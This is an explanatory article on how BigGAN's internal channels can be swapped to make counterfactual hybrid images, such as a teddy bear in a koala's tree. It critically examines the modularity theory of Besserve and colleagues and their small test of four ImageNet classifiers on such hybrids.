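# Counterfactual images from BigGAN as a test of what image classifiers rely on

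## What image classifiers, BigGAN and counterfactual images are

BigGAN is a neural network from 2018 that generates photograph-like pictures of a thousand kinds of thing, from ostriches to teddy bears. Image classifiers are programs that label pictures, and researchers who study them use BigGAN to make test pictures that would be hard to photograph. One shows a teddy bear sitting in the sort of tree where a koala would normally sit. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) made this picture by running BigGAN once to generate a teddy bear and once to generate a koala, and copying part of the computation from one run into the other. They gave pictures of this kind to four classifiers, which did not always agree on the label.

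Besserve and colleagues hold that a teddy bear in a tree is still a teddy bear, and most people would agree, so a classifier should label it "teddy". If it does, it relied on the object, at least in this picture, but we can't tell from the label alone whether it used the toy's outline or its plush surface. If the output is "koala", the tree may have influenced the classifier more than the toy did, or the toy may have picked up some koala features in the mixing, such as grey fur, which would make the label more reasonable. A label that fits neither would suggest that the picture looks unlike anything the classifier was trained on. We can therefore learn little from one label for one picture. We would learn more by comparing the same toy in the same pose in its usual surroundings and in the tree, with nothing else different. Counterfactual images are an attempt to supply that comparison.

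### Classifiers and shortcuts

An ImageNet classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The class with the highest number is the prediction. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, then more filters over the result, layer after layer. Training adjusts the filters to give the right class the highest number on as many training photographs as possible, but it doesn't require the classifier to rely on the objects in them. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between images and labels serves this goal if it carries over to the test photographs.

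*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard test but fails when conditions change. A common example is a network that identifies cows by detecting grass. It will label most cows correctly, because most photographs of cows have grass in them, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. A network can also make the reverse mistake and describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

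Why does the standard test not catch this? Geirhos and colleagues answer with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. On new images with the same arrangement all three rules score equally well, and no quantity of such images will separate them. Only images that break the arrangement can do so. When the experimenters used images in which position no longer gave away whether the shape was a star or a moon, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it had learned position. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, because its filters work the same way everywhere in the image. It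 has others open to it.)

The cow example is old, but better networks still have the same problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They ranked the pairings by how similar the pasted object's class was to that of the removed object. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. The models included vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

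A minority of backgrounds showed the opposite trend, more often scenes with human surroundings than scenes from nature. The steady decline appears when the distance between classes is based on how image models separate them; distances taken from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave curves with a different shape. The models still rely mostly on the object. Putting it on a plain background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Given backgrounds with no object, six representative models chose the right label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

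The obvious way to make counterfactual images is to cut an object out of one picture and paste it into another. But the cut leaves rough edges, and the light on the object may not match the light in the scene. A classifier can fail on a pasted cow because of these flaws. BigGAN is appealing here mainly because it generates the object and its surroundings in one computation, which might avoid such flaws.

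### BigGAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a training photograph or one of the generator's, and outputs an estimate between 0 and 1 that it is a photograph. In the original formulation, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, restate, both networks act on a single quantity:

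E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a photograph, z is the random input, G is the generator, D is the discriminator's estimate and E stands for an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity, which pushes its estimates towards 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images. Training also adjusts the generator to lower the quantity, which the generator can do only by producing images that the discriminator rates as photographs. BigGAN uses a variant of this formula, the hinge loss, in which the two networks have the same roles. After training, only the generator is of interest.

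Brock and colleagues built BigGAN in several sizes. The relevant one here is BigGAN-deep-256, which produces colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its random input, the latent, is a list of 128 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The user also chooses one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network looks up another 128 numbers that it learned for that class. A first layer turns these 256 numbers into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 2,048 channels, each of which holds one value per position. The grid then passes through twelve blocks of convolutional layers, which Besserve and colleagues call Gblocks. Every second block doubles the grid's width and height, which reach 256 by 256 after six doublings, and a last layer converts the channels into red, green and blue. Each grid position therefore covers a large part of the picture in the early blocks and a single pixel in the late ones.

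Two features of this design affect any attempt to edit it. First, the full list of latent and class numbers enters at the start and also goes directly into every Gblock, where it sets how strongly each channel is amplified or shifted. (The original, shallower BigGAN instead cut the latent into pieces and gave each block its own piece.) Second, a skip connection carries each block's input around the block and adds it to the output, so the block only modifies what it received. If someone overwrites some values in the middle of the seventh Gblock with values from another picture, the skip connection still carries the old values past the edit, and the eighth to twelfth blocks still receive the first picture's latent and class numbers. The resulting image therefore depends on both the edit and everything left unchanged.

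Users can also adjust BigGAN's output without changing the network. Brock and colleagues found that images improve if one redraws any number in the latent that lies beyond some threshold, which they called the truncation trick. The images also become less varied, because latents close to zero give images close to the most typical one. Without truncation, BigGAN-deep-256 has an Inception Score of about 171, a measure that rises when a standard classifier labels the images with confidence. Truncation can raise the score to about 233, the level of real validation photographs, while the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the generated images as a group differ from photographs, worsens from 6.9 to 8.1. At the highest possible score, 317, the distance worsens to about 27. Testing a classifier on heavily truncated images therefore means using pictures that classifiers already label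 with confidence, from a narrow range of poses and scenes.

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, called BigGAN the state of the art for generating images by class, but newer kinds of generator have since overtaken it. It remains useful partly because Brock and colleagues published the trained weights, so anyone can run it. It also covers the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the classifiers, so no translation between labels is necessary. Its internal activations, the values that its layers compute on the way from latent to image, can be inspected and changed. Brock and colleagues report that BigGAN does better with dogs, which are common in ImageNet and which they describe as distinguished mostly by texture, than with crowds, where the large-scale arrangement matters more. Because it renders texture better than structure, it is not a neutral tool for testing whether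 classifiers rely more on texture than on structure.

### Observing, intervening, and what would have been

The term "counterfactual" comes from the study of causation, where it has a stricter meaning than "a picture of something unusual". It requires a structural causal model, which is a set of functions that each compute one variable from its causes and its own random noise.

An imaginary small world could produce animal photographs by such a list. A coin toss picks a cow or a camel. The background depends on the animal. Nine times in ten, a cow gets grass and a camel gets sand, and otherwise the backgrounds are swapped. A separate random draw sets the pose. The camera then combines the animal, background and pose into a photograph.

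Someone who only observes this world collects new photographs and looks for patterns. They find that one in ten photographs with sand shows a cow. That figure is correct, and a classifier that learns it will do well on other photographs from the same world.

An intervention replaces one of the recipes. For example, an experimenter could make the background sand whatever the animal is. Half of the photographs with sand would then show cows, because a fair coin toss still decides the animal and the background no longer depends on it. Without the intervention, only one in ten photographs with sand shows a cow.

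A counterfactual describes how a particular image would have looked if something about it had been different. Suppose a photograph shows a cow on grass, head down and facing left, and we want to know how it would have looked with sand. We keep the coin toss and the draw for the pose as they were, set the background to sand, and run the recipes again. The result is the same cow in the same pose, on sand. Nobody can do this with a real photograph, because nobody knows all the chance events that produced it. It is easy with a generator because all the randomness is in the latent, so the same latent and label always give the same image. Besserve and colleagues define a counterfactual as the network's output when the computation of some internal variables is replaced and the latent is left unchanged.

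The counterfactual depends on which recipe the experimenter replaces. If the experimenter changes the animal from cow to camel in that same photograph and keeps all the chance draws, the background also changes from grass to sand, because its recipe still refers to the animal. BigGAN's class label behaves like the animal. When Brock and colleagues changed the label and kept the latent, the pose often stayed the same, but a new label can change both the object and the scene. An image in which both change is a valid counterfactual, but it can't show whether a classifier relies on the object or the scene.

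Changing the scene without changing the object requires an intervention further along in the generator, on something that controls only the scene. Such a component may not exist, because BigGAN's training did not require it to represent objects separately from their backgrounds, such as cows from grass. Besserve and colleagues looked for separable groups of channels in the trained network. Sauer and Geiger instead built the Counterfactual Generative Network, in which separate networks produce shape, texture and background.

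In either case, the counterfactual is the image that BigGAN or its successor would have produced. A photograph of a real koala in a tree might have looked different.

### Object, background, shape and texture

So far the words for the parts of a picture have had their everyday meaning. Measurements require more precise definitions, but these words are hard to define precisely.

The object is the thing that the class label names, and the background is everything else in the picture. The boundary between them can be unclear. A koala's grip on a branch is partly the koala's pose and partly the tree, and so is the shadow it casts. Even a background with the object removed can contain information about the object. Xiao and colleagues made background-only pictures by removing the rectangle around each object, but the rectangle still showed how large the object had been. A network they had trained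 only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of these pictures correctly, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among their nine broad classes.

Most of this literature follows the definitions of shape and texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They distinguish the silhouette, which is the outer outline, from the shape, which is all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. A texture is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a wall of bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. Colour counts as texture under this definition, since a patch of even grey is also the same throughout. Their best-known picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave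 "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this picture.

Shape and texture are harder to separate in a zebra than in a cat. A small square from a zebra's flank is clearly a texture, with stripes of similar width. Across the whole coat, the stripes are also part of the animal's shape. They run down the body, turn across the legs and narrow on the face, bending where the animal bends, so they act as contours inside its outline. Painting elephant skin over a zebra therefore removes some of its shape along with the stripes. If a classifier then stops labelling the image "zebra", this doesn't show that it relied on texture alone.

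The leopard raises a different problem. Its spots are spread evenly enough over much of its body to count as texture, although each is a broken ring with its own shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes of this kind. But leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, which are all ImageNet classes, have roughly the same build, and their markings are much of what tells them apart. A classifier that relies on those markings is doing what a zoologist would do. An image with a jaguar's outline and a leopard's coat has no plainly correct label, so a test that counts "jaguar" as the shape answer and "leopard" as the texture answer can measure a classifier's preference but doesn't show that the classifier is wrong.

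### Reliance and robustness

A classifier's reliance on a cue is how much its output changes when only that cue changes. Its robustness is how much accuracy it keeps when something that does not define the class changes. Published measures relate to one or the other. Shape bias measures how often a classifier's prediction matches an object's shape rather than its texture when the two disagree, and the BG-Gap is the accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class.

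A classifier can rely on backgrounds and still be robust to changes in them, though people often treat reliance and robustness as opposites. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. When all the backgrounds are swapped, ten labels that were right become wrong and ten that were wrong become right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the classifier is perfectly robust by the usual measure. Yet a fifth of the labels changed when only the backgrounds did, which shows considerable reliance on them. An average over many pictures can hide this reliance, so detecting it requires comparing the labels for each picture before and after the swap, with the object unchanged.

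By contrast, a classifier that relied only on an object's surface would not use the background, so the tree in the teddy bear image would not affect it. It would fail completely on a cat with an elephant's skin.

Real networks show a milder version of the same divergence. Xiao and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet. The least accurate labelled 15.7% of background-only pictures correctly and the most accurate 20.6%, though the rise was not smooth, and one network in between managed only 11.9%. When an object stood on a background from a random class, the least accurate network was right 56.1% of the time and the most accurate 77.6%. Background-only pictures show that a network can use a background, but not that it relies on one, because testing reliance means changing the background while holding an object constant, and these pictures contain no object. This difference explains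 how the same paper can report that more accurate models exploit backgrounds more and also that they tend to depend on them less.

Reliance also has a practical advantage over robustness because researchers can measure it without first deciding which label is right. To measure how much the tree contributes to "koala", they only need to change the tree and see how the output changes. To call the result a failure, they must also decide that the tree should not count. That decision is easy for a toy in plain view, but it can be harder when the object is unclear. Xiao and colleagues note that people use the background too, and that doing so may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. For example, a brown shape half hidden among eucalyptus leaves probably is a koala.

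## Finding separable parts inside a trained generator

To put a teddy bear in a koala's tree, Besserve and colleagues needed channels in BigGAN that affect the scene but not the bear. Nobody had assigned or labelled the channels' roles, so they first needed a definition of a separable part that a program could apply without labels. Most other researchers used statistical independence, which Besserve and colleagues considered too strict.

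### The problem with independence

The numbers in a generator's latent are independent of one another. Researchers call the latent disentangled if each number controls one property of the image, such as hair colour or the tilt of the head. Methods for learning such a latent without labels usually favour independence between the numbers during training.

Independent latent numbers can't each control a single property when the properties are correlated. In the imaginary world of cows and camels, nine cows in ten stand on grass. If one latent number determined the animal and another determined the background, half of the cows would stand on sand. A generator can reproduce the correct proportion only if some latent number affects both the animal and the background, so a generator that matches the photographs can't have a disentangled latent. Besserve and colleagues give the example of skin and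 hair colour, which are correlated in photographs of people.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) later proved a version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They assume that the true properties are correlated, the latent numbers are independent, and a smooth, reversible function connects the two. A model can then give the training data the highest possible probability if and only if its latent numbers mix the properties. They also trained 4,260 models on simple images with deliberately added correlations. In the training data for one group of 180 models, object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the model with the best disentanglement score had two latent numbers that each mixed size and angle. These models were variational autoencoders, which are trained to maximise a bound on the probability of the data. BigGAN is trained differently,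 but its discriminator can also learn that sand is rare behind cows, so its training should also favour latent numbers that mix correlated properties.

According to *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), no method can encode correlated properties in independent parts of a representation, even when the training data is fully labeled.

Independence is also too weak a condition, because it doesn't determine what each latent number controls. Suppose x and y are independent standard normal numbers, and x controls hair colour while y controls head tilt. Then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are independent standard normal numbers too. A second generator could take this pair as its latent and produce exactly the same images, but changing either number would change both hair colour and head tilt.

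### Parts that one can change separately

Besserve and colleagues instead ask what an experimenter can change in the generator without disturbing the rest. Even when two groups of channels vary together from image to image because they depend on the same latent numbers, the experimenter can overwrite one group and leave the other unchanged.

This leads them to distinguish two kinds of disentanglement, both of which concern a change T to the image, such as darkening the hair. The change is extrinsically disentangled if altering one latent number produces it:

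T(G(z₁, …, zₖ, …, zₙ)) = G(z₁, …, f(zₖ), …, zₙ)

Here G is the generator and f is some function of that one number. The change is intrinsically disentangled if altering a chosen group of internal channels produces it. To write this down, let c(z) be the values in the chosen channels of some layer, r(z) the values in the rest of that layer, and F the part of the generator that comes after it, so that G(z) = F(r(z), c(z)). The condition is then

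T(F(r, c)) = F(r, t(c))

where t alters only the chosen channels. T must also turn every image that the generator can produce into another image that it can produce. This second requirement is easy to overlook, and most of the theory depends on it.

If an experimenter sets the chosen channels to a value h, the counterfactual image is F(r(z), h). Besserve and colleagues call this a unit-level counterfactual, where the "unit" is the latent z. The intervention is faithful if, for every z, F(r(z), h) belongs to Y, the set of all images that the unedited generator can produce. For example, if a change of hair is faithful, the unedited generator could produce the same face with the new hair from some other latent.

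The first part of Proposition 1 is that an intervention on the chosen channels is faithful if and only if the change it makes to the image is intrinsically disentangled with respect to them. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, since intrinsic disentanglement requires only that the rest of the layer stay unchanged and that the image stay in Y, and an intervention on c always meets the first requirement. The second part is that setting the chosen channels to h is faithful if h is a value they sometimes take and they share no latent numbers with the rest of the layer. In symbols, c depends only on z_A and r only on z_B, where A and B are separate parts of the latent. If h is the value that c takes for some z′_A, then F(r(z_B), h) is the image that the generator would have produced from the latent (z′_A, z_B), so it is in Y.

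Both parts assume that the generator is continuous and reversible, so that no two latents give the same image. Besserve and colleagues do not test whether this holds for trained networks.

A module, in their sense, is a group of channels whose values are all compatible with all the values of the other channels. Let C be the set of values that c can take, R the set of values that r can take, and V the set of pairs (r, c) that occur together for some latent. The chosen channels are modular if

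V = R × C

The Cartesian product on the right-hand side contains every pairing of a value from R with a value from C. Proposition 2 states that if V = R × C and t maps C into C, then F(r, t(c)) is in Y for every pair (r, c) in V. That is, any change to a module is disentangled if the module can take the new values. This holds because (r, t(c)) is in R × C, which equals V, so some latent produces it.

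Modularity depends only on which combinations occur, regardless of how often. Cows on sand are rare in the imaginary world, but they exist, as do camels on grass. All four combinations of animal and background are possible, so the two are modular despite their strong correlation. If no cow ever stood on sand, they would not be modular. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) uses the same product condition as a training goal for latents. A related method, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), trains a model so that mixtures of its parts remain valid. With correlations added to a set of rendered scenes, one disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a drop smaller than the spread between training runs. So requiring valid combinations, without requiring independence, can work on simple images.

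The guarantee in Proposition 1 applies only to groups of channels that share no latent numbers. Because latent numbers are independent of one another, such groups are also statistically independent, a case the old approach could already handle. For correlated properties, which were the reason for the new definition, the theory defines a module but does not guarantee that a trained network contains one.

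### From random pairs to modules

To search for modules, the experimenter first draws two latents, z₁ and z₂, independently. The generator produces an image from each, called Original 1 and Original 2, and the experimenter stores one layer's activations from both runs. The experimenter then takes the activations from Original 1, replaces the values of the chosen channels with those from Original 2, and runs the remaining layers. The output is the hybrid, F(r(z₁), c(z₂)).

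Copying a channel's values from another run guarantees that they lie in C, because the generator produced them. Setting the channel to zero or to an arbitrary large number doesn't guarantee this, and a large number might saturate the later layers and ruin the image for reasons unrelated to the channel's usual role.

The influence map records how much the swap changes each pixel on average:

IM = E |F(r(z₁), c(z₂)) − G(z₁)|

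E is the average over both latents. Without the absolute value, changes in opposite directions would cancel out, for example if a channel made the hair lighter in half of the hybrids and darker in the other half. Besserve and colleagues then average over red, green and blue to get one number per pixel.

The method first computes a map of how strongly each channel influences each pixel, then groups channels with similar maps. Before the grouping, a small sliding window smooths each map by averaging neighbouring pixels, and a threshold at the 75th percentile turns it black and white, keeping only the quarter of pixels where the channel's influence is strongest. In a 64 by 64 image, about 1,024 of the 4,096 pixels remain whether the channel changes the picture drastically or hardly at all, so the final map shows where a channel's influence is concentrated but not how strong it is.

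The prepared maps form a table M with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as a product, M ≈ WH, where no entry of W or H is negative. H contains K template maps, and W contains the weight of each template in each channel's map. Because the templates can only add to one another, they tend to come out as distinct regions. Each channel joins the cluster of its highest-weighted template, and each cluster is a candidate module.

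The experimenter has to choose K, and Besserve and colleagues did so by checking whether the clusters were reproducible. They split the channel maps at random into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that one part was in both runs. They then matched the cluster labels between runs as well as possible and counted how many maps in the shared part had the same label both times. A good K gives high agreement, which means that the clusters are stable but not necessarily that they are modules.

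The clustering uses only location. This works well for faces because photographers and cropping tools place them in the same part of the frame, so hair is nearly always near the top. An ostrich can stand anywhere in a picture, so a map averaged over many ostriches will be blurred. An object's shape and texture are even harder to separate this way because both affect the same pixels.

### A three-pixel example

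A three-pixel picture is enough to show what an influence map measures. Suppose the latent consists of an object value O and a background value B, both uniform between 0 and 1. The centre pixel equals O, the border pixel equals B, and the pixel on the object's edge equals their average, (O + B)/2.

Swapping the object replaces O₁ with O₂ and keeps B₁. The centre changes by |O₂ − O₁|. For two independent uniform numbers, the probability that this difference exceeds t is (1 − t)², and integrating that from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1/3. The border does not change. The edge changes by half as much as the centre, or 1/6 on average.

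| Part swapped | Centre | Border | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Background | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Every hybrid here is faithful. The image with O₂ and B₁ is the one the generator would have produced from the latent (O₂, B₁).

Now suppose the generator computes the background partly from the object. The second latent number is U, also uniform, and the background value is b = (O + U)/2, so bright objects tend to have bright backgrounds. If we swap O and keep b, the centre still changes by 1/3 on average, the border by 0 and the edge by 1/6, so the object's influence map is the same as before. But for an object value of 0.9, the background can only lie between 0.45 and 0.95. If the first image had O₁ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, swapping in O₂ = 0.9 gives a picture that no latent could have produced.

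A hybrid is faithful only if some U between 0 and 1 would give the old background with the new object. The probability of this is 1 − |O₂ − O₁|, which averages 2/3, so a third of the hybrids are unfaithful. The influence map doesn't reveal this because it shows only where a group of channels acts, not whether the group is a module.

Proposition 3 gives conditions under which the clustering recovers the modules. It concerns an artificial generator in which K independent, uniform latent numbers each feed a separate group of hidden values. The image is a randomly weighted sum of all the groups, and each group must affect at least one pixel that no other group affects. Besserve and colleagues illustrate this with the borders of an image, which never belong to the object, and the centre, which never belongs to the background. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the groups are modules,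 and the factorisation is unique and recovers them, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the groups.

The first conclusion is built in, since each group has its own latent number. The second is more informative because it explains why factorising black-and-white maps is a sensible way to look for modules. In the three-pixel picture, for instance, the object's map includes the centre and the edge, and the background's map includes the border and the edge, so the centre and the border are enough to tell them apart. However, the proof counts any influence above zero, whereas the procedure keeps only the top quarter of pixels. The proof also assumes that the image is a plain sum of the groups' contributions, but a real generator has many non-linear layers between the edited layer and the image.

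### Three face generators

Besserve and colleagues first tried the procedure on generators trained on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. The simplest was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty intended to disentangle its latent. With three clusters, the templates covered the background, the face and the hair, and label agreement was above 90%. Agreement dropped considerably with a fourth cluster. The templates from the two runs were alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Factorisation gave more stable clusters than k-means, a standard clustering method. When Besserve and colleagues swapped the face cluster, the new face had the old hair around it, with no visible seam. Some individual channels, however, influenced several regions at once.

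In DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN with a similar architecture, three clusters again gave the most stable templates, but they matched the parts of a portrait less well. One combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. Another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the image, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so clusters can be stable and produce clean hybrids without matching parts that a person would name. An experimenter could not use these modules to change only the hair.

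The third generator, BEGAN, produces sharper faces at a higher resolution. Swapping channels in one layer had little visible effect, so Besserve and colleagues swapped matching clusters in both the fifth and sixth layers. Only one of the three modules controlled hair and background, which had little room in the more tightly cropped training photographs. Another affected the mouth, nose and eye contours, and the third affected the eyelids and the shape of the face.

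For BEGAN, they also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, using 10,000 images of each kind. The figures below are scaled so that the distance between photographs and unedited generated faces is 1.

| Images | Distance from photographs | Distance from unedited generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited generated faces | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, first module | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, second module | 1.143 | 0.093 |
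| Hybrids, third module | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrids are 2% to 16% further from photographs than the unedited faces are, which supports Besserve and colleagues' claim that hybridisation harms quality only mildly. Two separate batches of unedited faces would also differ a little from each other, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.036 is due to chance.

These distances are weaker evidence for faithfulness, because they compare whole groups of images, while faithfulness concerns each image. Copying values from random runs also keeps the overall mix of hairstyles and of faces the same, and changes only which hair goes with which face. A large collection of hybrids could therefore closely resemble the generator's usual output even if the generator could not produce many of them from any latent. A stricter test would search for the latent that best reproduces a given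 hybrid and measure how close the match is.

### Does the theory apply to BigGAN?

BigGAN does not meet the condition in Proposition 1. Brock and colleagues fed the entire latent to every Gblock, so every channel can depend on all 128 latent numbers, and no two groups have separate sources. The β-VAE and DCGAN also fail the condition, because their first layer mixes all the latent numbers before any convolution.

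The hybrids could still be faithful despite failing the condition, because it is sufficient but not necessary. But exact faithfulness seems unlikely. A layer of BigGAN contains thousands of values that depend on the latent. Suppose the chosen channels alone determine the whole latent, and so do the remaining channels alone. Then only z₁ gives the values that the hybrid keeps, and only z₂ gives the values that it copies. No single latent gives both, so the combination can't arise in an unedited run. The hybrid image could still belong to Y if later layers erased the mismatch, but we should generally expect it to lie at least slightly outside Y.

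The inputs to the later Gblocks still come from Original 1, so a faithful hybrid would need one latent and one label that agree with the kept channels, the copied channels and these later inputs. In a swap between a teddy bear and a koala, the two runs also have different labels. The formal definition assumes inputs that vary continuously over an interval, but BigGAN's 1,000 labels are discrete.

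Modularity in BigGAN is therefore at best approximate. In the published abstract, Besserve and colleagues claim only that the generators they studied are modular "to a certain degree". That degree has to be judged by looking at the hybrids, and the procedure does produce recognisable objects in foreign scenes from BigGAN. Sauer and Geiger train separate networks instead, so they don't need to search for separable parts.

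### Images that the generator could not have made

A perfectly faithful hybrid is an image that the generator could have produced anyway, which limits its value for testing a classifier. Faithful edits would still be useful because they would supply as many matched pairs as an experimenter wanted, such as the same cow on grass and on sand, which random sampling almost never produces.

But some of the most interesting test images combine things that never occurred together in training. Besserve and colleagues motivate their work with the human ability to imagine an elephant in a china shop. If BigGAN can't produce that scene from any latent, a faithful edit can't produce it either. They acknowledge that an unfaithful edit may give either a damaged image or a valid picture of something new, and their definition of faithfulness excludes both.

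Träuble and colleagues found that their models could generate combinations of properties missing from the training data, even though the models' latents mixed those properties. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (2020), Besserve, Sun and colleagues explicitly aimed to go beyond the training data. They used the clustering procedure to find the channels in a face generator's last hidden layer that control hair, then changed the weights that turn those channels into colours. The generator then produced faces with fluorescent hair, which is very rare in the training photographs, without changing the shape of the haircuts.

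The same work gives a reason to doubt that this will always succeed. A generator could have two layers, where the first marks the positions of two eyes and the second draws an eye at each mark. Stretching the first layer's output would then move the eyes apart without changing their size. But other pairs of layers can produce exactly the same training images. For example, the first layer might do part of the drawing, in which case stretching its output would distort the eyes. The training images therefore don't determine which generator we get.

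Besserve, Sun and colleagues show in a simplified model that ordinary training tends towards the wrong one. Each layer has one number per channel, a in the first and b in the second, and the image depends only on the product c = ab. In the true process, a and b are unrelated across channels. They measure this with the ratio

⟨a²b²⟩ / (⟨a²⟩⟨b²⟩)

where the angle brackets are averages over channels. The ratio is close to 1 when the layers are unrelated. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, gradually moves both numbers towards √c, so they become large in the same channels and the ratio rises to ⟨c²⟩/⟨c⟩². If c is 1 in half of the channels and 3 in the other half, that is 5/4.

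Their experiments on faces partly agree with this. They stretched the activations of a trained variational autoencoder horizontally by a factor of 1.5. At an intermediate layer, the eyes moved apart and mostly kept their size, as the theory requires of well-separated layers. At a finer layer, the same stretch left artefacts after 10,000 training steps and worse ones after another 40,000. Adding a training term that keeps the ratio near 1 reduced the artefacts. So longer training does not necessarily make a generator better to edit, although this evidence comes from stretching activations in small face generators, not from swapping channels in BigGAN.

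A test image from an edited generator is easiest to trust when BigGAN could have produced it unedited, because the edit then has not introduced a new kind of flaw that could explain a classifier's mistake. If a hybrid image lies outside BigGAN's range, a classifier that mislabels it may be reacting to the unfamiliar combination or to damage from the edit. A person then has to look at the picture to judge whether it still shows, for example, a teddy bear in a tree.

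## Testing classifiers with edited BigGAN activations

Besserve and colleagues used the published BigGAN-deep-256 unchanged, looked for modules in it and made hybrids from two pairs of ImageNet classes. One pair was cock (rooster) and ostrich. The other was koala and teddy bear, which they describe as more challenging because the two objects are of different kinds. They then tested four classifiers on the koala and teddy bear hybrids.

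As with the face generator BEGAN, swapping channels in two successive layers gave clearer hybrids. In BigGAN, these were two of the four convolutional layers inside a Gblock. The second swap probably helps because each layer computes its values from all the channels of the layer before. After a single swap, the next layer mixes the copied values with the kept ones, so the copied features can fade. Swapping the matching channels in that next layer as well gives those channels exactly the values they had in the other picture.

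A swap between a cock and an ostrich in the seventh Gblock changed the background and left a very similar bird in the foreground. The koala and teddy swaps gave more varied results. One hybrid shows a teddy bear in a tree. Another, which Besserve and colleagues call a "teddy-koala", has the texture of the toy and the colour of the animal, against a plain, wood-like indoor background. The teddy bear in a tree could test whether a classifier relies on the background. The teddy-koala is less suitable for this, because a classifier that labels it "koala" may be responding to the colour of the fur.

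### What changes at each depth

Besserve and colleagues repeated the swaps in Gblocks 4 to 7, with three modules in each block. The fourth Gblock outputs a 16 by 16 grid of activations, so each position corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide in the image. The seventh outputs a 32 by 32 grid, where each position corresponds to a square 8 pixels wide. Eight more blocks of the generator run after an edit in the fourth Gblock, and five run after an edit in the seventh.

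The hybrids do not progress simply from coarse to fine. Swaps in the fourth Gblock render the object's texture well. In the fifth, swapping one of the cock and ostrich modules produces a bird whose shape mixes the two species. In the sixth, one of the koala and teddy modules gives poorer pictures than the others. In the seventh, a swap can change the background while leaving the bird nearly unchanged. Swaps close to the output alter the pixels only slightly.

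An experimenter who wants to change only the background therefore has to search the modules and blocks for one that does this. The clustering can't identify the right one because it is based only on location.

### Four classifiers and three hybrids

All four classifiers were convolutional networks that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-V2-50 has 50 layers and uses skip connections, as BigGAN does. Inception-V3 applies filters of several sizes in parallel, and Inception-ResNet-V2 combines that design with skip connections. NASNet-Large has an architecture found by automatic search.

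Besserve and colleagues plotted each classifier's recognition rate against the depth of the edit. This rate is the average for "the most recognized original class", which is either teddy bear or koala. It tends to rise as the edits move towards the generator's output, where the hybrids differ little from the originals. The classifiers differ clearly at Gblocks 5 and 6, where Inception-ResNet-V2 performs best.

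They also list the answers of all four classifiers for three hybrids, which they describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings.

| Hybrid | ResNet-V2-50 | Inception-V3 | NASNet-Large | Inception-ResNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | koala | koala | koala | koala |
| Middle | koala | koala | teddy | teddy |
| Right | koala | teddy | teddy | koala |

Besserve and colleagues count "teddy" as the right answer for every hybrid. By that standard, NASNet-Large is right twice, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2 once each, and ResNet-V2-50 never. They conclude in the caption that NASNet-Large is more robust to the change of context than the others, but in the main text they favour Inception-ResNet-V2.

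Three pictures are too few to rank four classifiers. NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-V2 gave different answers for only one, the right-hand hybrid. NASNet-Large and ResNet-V2-50 differed on two, and NASNet-Large was right both times. But if two equally good classifiers disagree on two pictures, and exactly one of them is right each time, there is a 50% chance that the same one is right both times.

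It is also unclear how Besserve and colleagues selected the pictures. The caption describes them as randomly chosen, while the main text introduces them as examples on which the classifiers disagree. If disagreement was the reason for including them, the table can't tell us how often the classifiers disagree. (They all agree on the left-hand hybrid, which fits the caption better.)

### What the recognition rate measures

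The recognition rate presumably covers many more pictures, but it counts whichever original class the classifier recognises more often, whether that class supplied the object or the background.

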